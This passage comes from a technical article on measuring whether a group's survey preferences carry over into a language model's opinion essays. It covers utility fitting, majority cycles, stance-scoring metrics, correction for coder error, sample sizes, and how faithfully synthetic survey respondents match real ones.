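| 40% | Plain colours | No uniforms | Full uniform |

A full uniform beats each of the other policies 60 to 40, so it averages 60%. Plain colours gets only 40% against a full uniform but 100% against no uniforms, so it averages 70%. The learned utilities therefore rank plain colours first, and a model that followed them would write in favour of plain colours even though 60% of members would vote for a full uniform over it.

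The random-utility formula in *Utility Engineering* can lead to a different essay. It gives each outcome its own spread, so it can fit these votes closely by assigning the full uniform the highest average utility and a very wide spread. A model that followed the averages would then argue for the full uniform. The two essays are equally faithful to the votes, and the choice between them depends on the formula, which a developer may have picked for convenience.

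The spread is useful in itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same formula to train a model on human ratings of chatbot replies, without telling it which raters had judged helpfulness and which had judged harmlessness. The replies themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness ratings alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings alone, and 0.53 for the two sets combined. The rest showed up as spread, which indicated that the raters were applying different standards. A developer could treat a wide spread as a warning against writing a lukewarm essay about a divisive policy. Or the developer could rank policies by the low end of their range, which would favour plain colours because nobody in the table puts that policy last.

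### Majorities that go in a circle

Sometimes no set of utilities matches the majority's choice on every pair of options. Suppose a third of the group ranks a full uniform first, plain colours second and no uniforms third. Another third ranks plain colours first, no uniforms second and a full uniform third. The last third ranks no uniforms first, a full uniform second and plain colours third. Then two thirds of the group prefer a full uniform to plain colours, two thirds prefer plain colours to no uniforms, and two thirds prefer no uniforms to a full uniform.

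This is a Condorcet cycle. Like contradictory majorities on linked claims, it can arise even when every member's views are consistent. Utilities are numbers, which can't be ranked in a cycle, so any utilities for these three policies must contradict at least one of the majorities. The Borda method gives all three policies the same utility, so a model with those utilities would be indifferent among them, although every member has a clear favourite.

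Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, utilities can match all of a group's majority choices if and only if there are no such cycles. They also prove that if at least three people rank the options at random, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. This second result still holds, within limits, if some options are more popular than others.

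But people don't rank policies at random. If each member prefers policies closer to her own position on a scale from strict to lenient, majorities can't form a cycle. One cycle among 373 outcomes would also affect only a few of the thousands of possible comparisons. Small samples may be a bigger problem, because they can create cycles that don't exist in the population. If 60% of members prefer a full uniform to plain colours, plain colours to no uniforms, and a full uniform to no uniforms, separate votes by six citizens on each pair will still form a cycle about 7% of the time.

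When the group's choices form a real cycle, a developer could stop using utilities for that question. Liu and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that win head-to-head comparisons with a rival's. In the example above, the best strategy is to argue for each policy a third of the time. Like the maximal lottery described earlier, this method produces modal essays on the ordinary uniforms question and sampled essays on this one.

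### Three tests for transfer

Whether a group's preferences have transferred to essays depends on what the developer wanted the model to learn. The simplest aim is for the model to lean in the *right direction*. Testers could ask for essays on pairs of outcomes left out of training, record which outcome each essay favours, and check whether most people in a large sample prefer the same one. Modal and lukewarm essays on uniforms would both pass, while 40% of sampled essays would fail.

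A stricter aim is for the essay to match the strength of the group's preferences. A tester could measure this by varying the quantities in each essay question, as Mazeika and colleagues did with choices to infer GPT-4o's trade-offs. The model would write about uniforms that cost a family £20, £50 or £100 a year, and the tester would note the price at which its essays stop supporting them. The group's members would answer the same questions. Their prices and the model's would be easier to compare than a judge's ratings of how convinced each essay sounds. In a group with two strong camps, opponents might reject uniforms at any price, so the developer would first have to decide how to combine the members' answers into one target.

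A third aim is the *same ranking*. The tester collects essays on many pairs of outcomes, treats each essay's stance as a choice, and fits utilities to those choices. Transfer succeeds if these utilities rank the outcomes in the order that the group's own choices imply. An occasional essay on the wrong side may not change the ranking, because other pairs contain the same outcomes. If the group's choices form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), there is no correct order to recover.

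The table shows how each kind of essay would do if the model had learned the group's shares perfectly.

| Essay | Right direction | Right strength | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Yes | No, a 60% majority looks like a 95% one | Order only |
| Sampled | In 60% of essays on uniforms | Only if a small gap in utility is correct | Order and gaps, given enough essays |
| Lukewarm | Yes | Only if a small gap in utility is correct | Order, and gaps if judges can rate conviction |
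| Overview | Takes no side | Expresses no preference | Only from any shares it reports |

The modal essay suits a developer who cares only about the direction or order of the model's preferences. A developer who also wants the right strength needs to know how much members care. The best essay may then argue for uniforms with conviction but state the cost at which they stop being worthwhile.

Giving a model a preference of a chosen strength is also difficult. *Where Paths Split* (2026) describes a way to set how far a model judges actions by their consequences rather than by moral duties. Llama's answers followed the setting fairly closely. Vicuna, another open model, showed a 61% tendency to judge by consequences when that setting was at its maximum, lower than its 81% with no adjustment.

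### Whether utilities reach the prose

Later research gives mixed evidence on whether preferences measured by A/B choices affect anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays in a competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the essay won. Judges who didn't know the prize compared essays written for high-utility outcomes with essays written for low-utility ones. They preferred the high-utility essay 50.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised the win rate to 84.0%.

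This tests effort, so it doesn't rule out an effect on stance. A model might write equally well whatever the prize and still argue for the policies it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' advice about donations followed their measured preferences, and the side an essay takes is more like advice than like writing quality.

Two other experiments suggest that preferences can reach beyond A/B answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. The models' preferences were still stable, and they were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained 50 models to pick a certain word from a short list. After training, an internal signal that tracks how highly a model values something was strongest for that word in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%, and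 the increase carried over to ordinary sentences containing the word. But neither experiment gave a model a group's preferences and then checked which side its essays took, and apparently nobody else has done so since *Utility Engineering*.

The closest evidence comes from training that didn't aim at target utilities. Dierking and colleagues shifted models' free-form answers by training them toward one side, whereas Jo found no discernible change after training on how a group's opinions were split. The two studies differ in many other ways. If the pattern holds, though, developers who want essays that take the majority's side may have to train models only on which side the majority chose. A model trained that way can't learn from its targets whether uniforms won by 60 to 40 or by 95 to 5.

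## How the choice of essay decides whether transfer to synthetic respondents succeeded

A model that stands in for survey respondents has to reproduce the group's split of opinion in whatever it writes. If it can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 95–5 split, it is of little use to a survey researcher, because surveys measure that difference. A tester might check this by requesting 100 opinion essays on school uniforms and counting how many argue for each side. But the same 100 essays can pass or fail depending on which kind of essay the tester wanted.

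### Three scores for the same essays

The table gives scores for 100 essays of each kind for the group in which 60% favour uniforms. Majority agreement is the share of essays that take the majority's side, which is roughly how Zhao and colleagues scored their models. Distance is the total variation distance between the distribution of stances in the essays and in the group. Coverage is the average share of the two positions that an essay presents.

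| 100 essays | Majority agreement | Distance from the group | Coverage per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Sampled | about 0.60 | about 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Overview, if coders mark "both" | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overview, if coders toss a coin | about 0.50 | about 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Overview, if coders pick the side with more support | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

The sampled essays miss a distance of zero only because 100 random draws rarely split exactly 60/40.

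The first two scores require every essay to take a side, and an overview doesn't, so the same overviews score differently in the three rows depending on how they are coded. If coders can mark "both", the essays' shares are 0% for, 0% against and 100% both. These have no overlap with the group's 60% and 40%, so the overviews get the largest possible distance. If coders must choose a side and toss a coin, the overviews look four times closer to the group than modal essays do. If they instead follow the larger percentage in the text, the overviews look identical to modal essays.

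### False verdicts

A tester who scores a faithful sampler by how often its essays agree with the majority will count the 40 essays against uniforms as mistakes and report that training worked 60% of the time. Over many questions, such a model's score is the average size of the majority. A developer who tries to raise that score will end up training the model not to express the minority's views.

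On the same score, a collapsed model that can no longer argue against uniforms gets a perfect 1.00. So does a model that learned nothing about the group but happened to favour uniforms before training.

Distance can mislead a tester who wanted modal essays. If a group splits 60/40, a model with no information about the group that argues each side half the time has a distance of 0.10, while a model that has learned which side is larger and always argues it has a distance of 0.40. A small distance can also hide a missing opinion. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70/20/10 and a model splits 70/30/0, so the distance is 0.10 even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

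Pooling several questions can hide a model's complete collapse to the majority view. Suppose 60% of the group favour uniforms and 40% favour banning phones. A model that writes modal essays always supports uniforms and never the ban. Across both questions, half of its essays and half of the group's answers are in favour, so the pooled distance is zero. When each question is measured separately, the distance is 0.40 for both.

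Overviews are likely to look like a failure to transfer, even if each one correctly reports 60% support. But covering both sides isn't evidence of transfer either, since many assistants do that without any survey training. In Jo's experiment, training reduced a small Llama model's average error on unseen multiple-choice questions from 0.22 to 0.13, but its free-form answers did not noticeably change. That is a failure for someone who wanted sampled essays. If someone wanted overviews and the model already wrote them, the unchanged answers would pass even though nothing had transferred.

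The result also depends on whether the tester compares the essays with the group or with the model's own multiple-choice answers. If the trained model chooses option A 70% of the time and favours uniforms in 70% of its essays, the transfer is perfect. The essays are still ten points away from the group, but only because the model's multiple-choice answers were already off by that much.

### Turning prose into survey answers

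Researchers have to turn each text into an answer before they can calculate any of these scores. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting a survey answer from a model, using ten open models and four political surveys from the US and Germany. They simulated 32 million answers, with each prompt describing one real respondent.

The simplest method reads the probabilities of the first token, the same probabilities that training on answer shares adjusts. The method closest to an essay test has the model answer freely and then sort its own text into one of the survey's options. The table shows how three methods changed the total variation distance from real voters' choices, compared with first-token probabilities and averaged over groups such as women or people from one state. Negative numbers mean less error.

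| Method | US, 2016 | Germany, 2017 | Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | +0.045 | −0.165 | −0.287 |
| State a probability for every option | −0.028 | −0.219 | −0.296 |
| Answer freely, then sort the text | +0.072 | −0.174 | −0.306 |

Free text came much closer than first-token probabilities to the German voters' opinions, but was further from the American voters' opinions. A tester who used only one of these surveys could therefore draw the wrong general conclusion about free text. These models were not trained on answer shares. Such training would improve the first-token probabilities, so it might change the ranking.

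Having each simulated person state probabilities gave the most consistent results, perhaps because this preserves a minority's share, which disappears when everyone gives the likelier answer. Ahnert and colleagues also list the American voters who were hardest to predict from their descriptions, including an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas who reported voting for Hillary Clinton. A model that always writes what someone of that description would probably say will leave such people out.

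Some surveys ask for a rating instead of a choice. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) has the model answer in words, then converts the answer into a rating by comparing its meaning with that of reference statements. The paper notes that when models give numbers directly, the numbers cluster too closely around typical values.

A larger study of stances in writing comes from Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*. They took 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots and combined them with 212 political issues. Each issue appeared in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which gave about 2.5 million prompts. They tested eight models from 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt. A judge model placed every response on a scale:

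1. only in favour
2. mostly in favour, with a brief mention of the other side
3. neutral or ambivalent
4. mostly against
5. only against

With neutral prompts, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses had the same label on 180 of the 212 issues. That label was for one side on 111 of those issues and neutral on 69, with refusals labeled separately. A model may therefore have a strong default stance before anyone trains it on a group, so a transfer test has to run the untrained model on the same requests. For modal essays, the most informative questions are those where the group's majority disagrees with the untrained model.

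The models also hedged when told which side to take. When the prompt presented an issue positively, GPT-4o-mini's texts were usually "mostly in favour" on 77 issues. When the prompt was negative, they were usually "mostly against" on 86. Testers therefore need a rule for classifying an essay that argues against uniforms but includes a sentence on their benefits. It takes a side, but a lenient coder might also count it as covering both positions.

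For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters who had answered the same questions on a website. They scored both groups by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 issues, but more extreme than either party on ten. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5.

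On that measure the uniforms group scores +0.20, and so would a faithful sampler. A model that writes modal essays would score +1.00. A model that argues each side half the time would score 0, and so would one that writes overviews, because neutral texts count for neither side. The difference in shares is a reasonable test for sampled essays, but testers should also report how many texts were neutral.

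### Coder mistakes and the number of essays

When two people labelled 500 of the *IssueBench* responses, they disagreed on only 14. The judge model was less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines missed and wrongly assigned labels, and 1 is perfect). Merging the "only" and "mostly" labels raised the score to 0.88. The judge almost never confused the two sides, so the remaining errors must mostly involve neutral texts or refusals. Such errors are a problem for a tester who needs to tell overviews from one-sided essays.

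Even a fairly good coder shifts the measured share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that carries over to stances:

$$\text{measured share} = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the true share of essays in favour, $q_1$ is the chance that the coder correctly labels an essay in favour, and $q_0$ is the same chance for an essay against. If the coder mislabels 10% of the essays on each side and the true share is 60%, the measured share is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. A model that always writes in favour of uniforms appears to do so 90% of the time.

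Coding errors are worse when they affect one side more than the other. Suppose the coder misreads 30% of the essays against uniforms, perhaps because they concede a point, but only 10% of those in favour. If a model favours uniforms in 40% of its essays, the coder would count 54% as in favour, and the tester would report the wrong majority.

A tester who knows the error rates can undo the shift:

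$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{measured share} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the 58%, this gives 0.48/0.80, or 60% again. The tester has to estimate the error rates from essays that people have also labelled, which adds some uncertainty that Lee and colleagues recommend including in the confidence interval. The labelled essays needn't have the same mix of stances as the test essays, because the formula treats the two error rates separately.

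The number of essays matters as much as the coding. To tell a model that favours uniforms 60% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time, a tester needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

essays. The constants correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 essays, that chance is about one in two. A coder who errs 10% of the time shrinks the visible difference to eight points and raises the requirement to about 305. If the tester has to estimate both shares, for instance by comparing the model before and after training, the requirement is about 388 essays from each version.

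Modal essays are much easier to detect. A faithful sampler would favour uniforms six times in a row less than 5% of the time.

Most testers will use many questions with fewer essays on each, so chance alone will produce some distance from the group. With 20 essays per question, even a perfect sampler would be about 0.09 away from a 60/40 group on average. Testers should report this figure next to the model's score, or readers may mistake chance for a fault in the model.

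### Reasons that people give

Wu and Bodhwani point out that matching answer shares doesn't show that a model has recovered people's reasons, so that claim needs separate evidence. Written answers are useful to researchers in large part because they give reasons. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) argues that open-ended answers can reveal attitudes and ways of framing an issue that fixed options would hide.

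*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and language models' answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle respondents' data. The typical model answer mentioned four themes, and the typical human answer only one. Nearly 30% of people's answers included a request to delete the data, compared with 11% of the models'. Although the models' answers typically mentioned more themes, they resembled one another more than people's did, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535 compared with 0.347.

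Essays against uniforms could go wrong in the same way. Each might mention cost, comfort and conformity, though real opponents often care about only one of them. Counting the reasons in each essay would make the model look better than people, but a researcher couldn't use that count to find out how many opponents mainly object to the cost.

People sometimes write more than models. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of how people use websites, human participants tended to give longer explanations of their clicks than synthetic ones did. The synthetic explanations were still less varied in meaning (0.70 compared with 0.76).

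A tester can use the same distance measure to compare the essays' reasons with the group's, taking each side separately. Suppose half of the real opponents mainly object to the cost of uniforms, 30% to the discomfort and 20% to the conformity. If every essay against uniforms is mainly about cost, the distance for opponents' reasons is 0.5, even if the essays' stances match the group's exactly. To make this comparison, the tester has to ask some real members to explain their views.

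Their explanations could also serve as training data. In *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner (2025) used about 1,000 answers from an American survey that asked what AI means to people. Five models that had not been fine-tuned differed sharply from the respondents in length and vocabulary. GPT-3.5 Turbo came much closer after fine-tuning on 100 of the human answers. One of its answers was "Soulless software created by the devil himself". Huang and colleagues measured length, readability and vocabulary, so their results don't show whether each opinion appeared as often as it should. But the results suggest that training on a small amount of human prose can change a model's prose in ways that training on the letters of survey answers may not.

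### Subgroups and individuals

Many people use synthetic respondents to compare groups, and accurate totals are weak evidence that a model does this well. *Population Fidelity* (2026) separates the accuracy of each group's answers, the amount of variation between groups, and the pattern of that variation. The models it tested came close to the centre of human answers but rarely reproduced the pattern of differences between groups.

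Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how such errors could affect a decision. They gave four models the demographic details of real respondents to an American survey and to the World Values Survey. When asked for probabilities, the models mostly came close to the overall American answers, but they exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. Someone using the models to find the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

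Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict individuals' answers. They compared the models with a table that lists the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while models that gave a single answer were right 17% to 25% of the time.

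The table is useful because accuracy on individuals can mislead by itself. Without any information about the person, always guessing "favours uniforms" is right more often than sampling, for the same reason that a random member agrees more often with a modal essay than with a sampled one. A tester who ranks models by individual accuracy may therefore choose one that no longer gives the minority's view. Suchecki and Florès propose a better standard, that a synthetic respondent's answers should be about as predictable from its description as those of matching real people.

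Researchers often have answers from a small pilot and want a model to simulate everyone else's. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Mean* with a 2020 South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated true and false claims about COVID-19. They used 74 people as the pilot and tried to simulate the other 1,392. They calculated from the ratings how well each person told true claims from false ones, and then scored the simulations in three ways.

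*Structural fidelity* means traits such as age and open-mindedness relate to this ability as they do in real people. *Marginal fidelity* means the ability has the right spread across the population. *Individual fidelity* means each simulated person's ability follows that of the corresponding real person. In the table, structural and individual fidelity are better when closer to 1, while marginal fidelity is measured as an error, so lower is better.

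| Method | Structural | Marginal (error) | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the person, ask about all claims together | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Describe the person, ask about one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Ask about all claims together, with five pilot respondents as examples | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tune on the pilot, model writes its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tune on the pilot, added classifier picks the answers | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

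Adding examples gave the second-best spread of abilities and the worst relationships, so a researcher who checked only the spread would have chosen badly for any study of who believes false claims. The two fine-tuned versions used the same model and the same 74 people, but the one that had to write its answers did much worse than the one with a classifier. Good multiple-choice predictions may therefore not carry over to text. However, Choi and colleagues trained each version only once, and even the written answers were labels from a fixed list.

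The best method still accounted for only about 14% of the differences between individuals. Its structural score fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among conservatives, but the size of that drop is unclear because there were only 215 conservatives and the uncertainty interval runs from 0 to 0.65.

Researchers who want to test arguments on synthetic respondents need another kind of evidence, that the respondents react as people do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven tests on nine recent models, using data from 20 human sources. In one experiment, people rated policy arguments attributed to different messengers. Changing the messenger moved their ratings by an average of 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The models' average errors in predicting these changes ranged from 0.23 to 1.10 points, so the worst model's average error was about twice the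 size of the average effect.

Giving a model more information about each person doesn't reliably improve its predictions. Chidichimo and colleagues found that adding earlier survey answers and a summary of the person's self-description reduced Gemini's prediction error by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same information seemed to make Mistral's predictions slightly worse.

### Accurate estimates from inaccurate essays

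A researcher with some real answers can correct a biased simulation. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, did this with 100 people per question. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \text{average of all synthetic answers} + \text{average of (real − synthetic) for the 100 people}$$

They tested the method on two Pew questions and a food diary, in which people list what they ate the day before. One of their models had been fine-tuned on SubPOP's answer shares, and the diary required it to write free text. Its estimate of average daily calories was off by 181%, compared with 88% for prompting with demographic details alone. On the Pew questions the two methods did about equally well. A food diary is very different from an opinion essay, but this poor result comes from one of the few direct tests of free text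 after training on a group's answer shares.

When the correction gave unreliable synthetic answers less weight, the SubPOP-trained model's error fell to about 3% on average across all three tasks. But the correction changes only the estimate, not the texts. Suppose every synthetic essay favours uniforms, and 60 of the 100 real parents do. The synthetic average is 100%, the correction is −40 points, and the estimate is 60%. All the information about the split came from the parents. A corrected estimate is therefore no evidence that training transferred to the essays.

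Krsteski and colleagues advise using most of a limited supply of human answers for the correction rather than for fine-tuning. A tester needs to keep some answers out of fine-tuning anyway, because answers the model has trained on can't show how well it does with new people.

### A reporting rule

Before generating any essays, testers should name the kind of essay they want, the group it should represent, and the measure they will use to judge success. Chidichimo and colleagues set no universal pass mark, because a simulation can be good enough for one study and useless for another. Wu and Bodhwani propose a similar minimum standard, under which researchers also report how they collected people's judgments and obtained the model's responses. For claims about subgroups, researchers would also report the number of people in each and the uncertainty.

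For a model standing in for the uniforms group, the statement might read: "We want sampled essays for parents in this district, as surveyed this spring. We will request 400 essays on each question before training and 400 after. We will measure the average gap between the share of essays taking each position and the share of parents holding it, corrected for coder error. Training has transferred if that gap falls by at least half." Someone who wanted modal essays would measure majority agreement instead and include questions on which the untrained model usually takes the minority's side. For overviews, one could measure coverage and the error in any percentages they state.

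A tester could still choose a measure that the model was sure to pass. Reporting the model's score before fine-tuning makes this easy to spot, because a test that the model already passed can't show transfer. Testers should also publish, for every question, how many essays argued for, argued against, argued both sides or were refused. Readers who wanted a different kind of essay can then calculate the other stance scores from these counts.
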